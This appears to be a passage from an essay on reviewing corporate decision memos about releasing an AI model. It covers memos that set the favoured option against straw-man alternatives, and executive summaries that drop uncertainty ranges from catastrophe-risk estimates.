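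Another sign is a memo that compares the favoured option with two that nobody wants. A memo might compare general release, worth $19 billion, with release without any safeguards, worth $10 billion, and shelving the model, worth nothing. This leaves out vetted access. It also leaves out general release with the stronger safeguards from the safety-budget example, which would be worth about $160 million more. A reviewer can test for this by asking who at the company supports each alternative and under what assumptions it would win. Inviting the people who argued for a different plan to write it up themselves works better than asking the memo's author to be fair to it.

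Summaries for executives often leave out the uncertainty. Suppose the full analysis gives option A an average added chance of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000, with a plausible range up to 1 in 500, but the one-page summary gives only the average. Executives will see that A is $7.2 billion better than B, but not that at 1 in 500 A's net benefit is zero and B is $8 billion better. The Lewis committee made the same complaint about the summary of the Reactor Safety Study.

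The person who shortens the report may replace a range with a single number because it is easier to read, without intending to mislead anyone. A company can require any summary that gives an estimate to also give its range and the point at which another option becomes best. Here that takes one more sentence: "Option B is better if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 1,000, and we can't rule that out." The same rule should cover outside assessments. Apollo has promised to list the questions it couldn't assess. If a launch announcement quoted Apollo's conclusions without that list, it would give readers more confidence in them than Apollo has.
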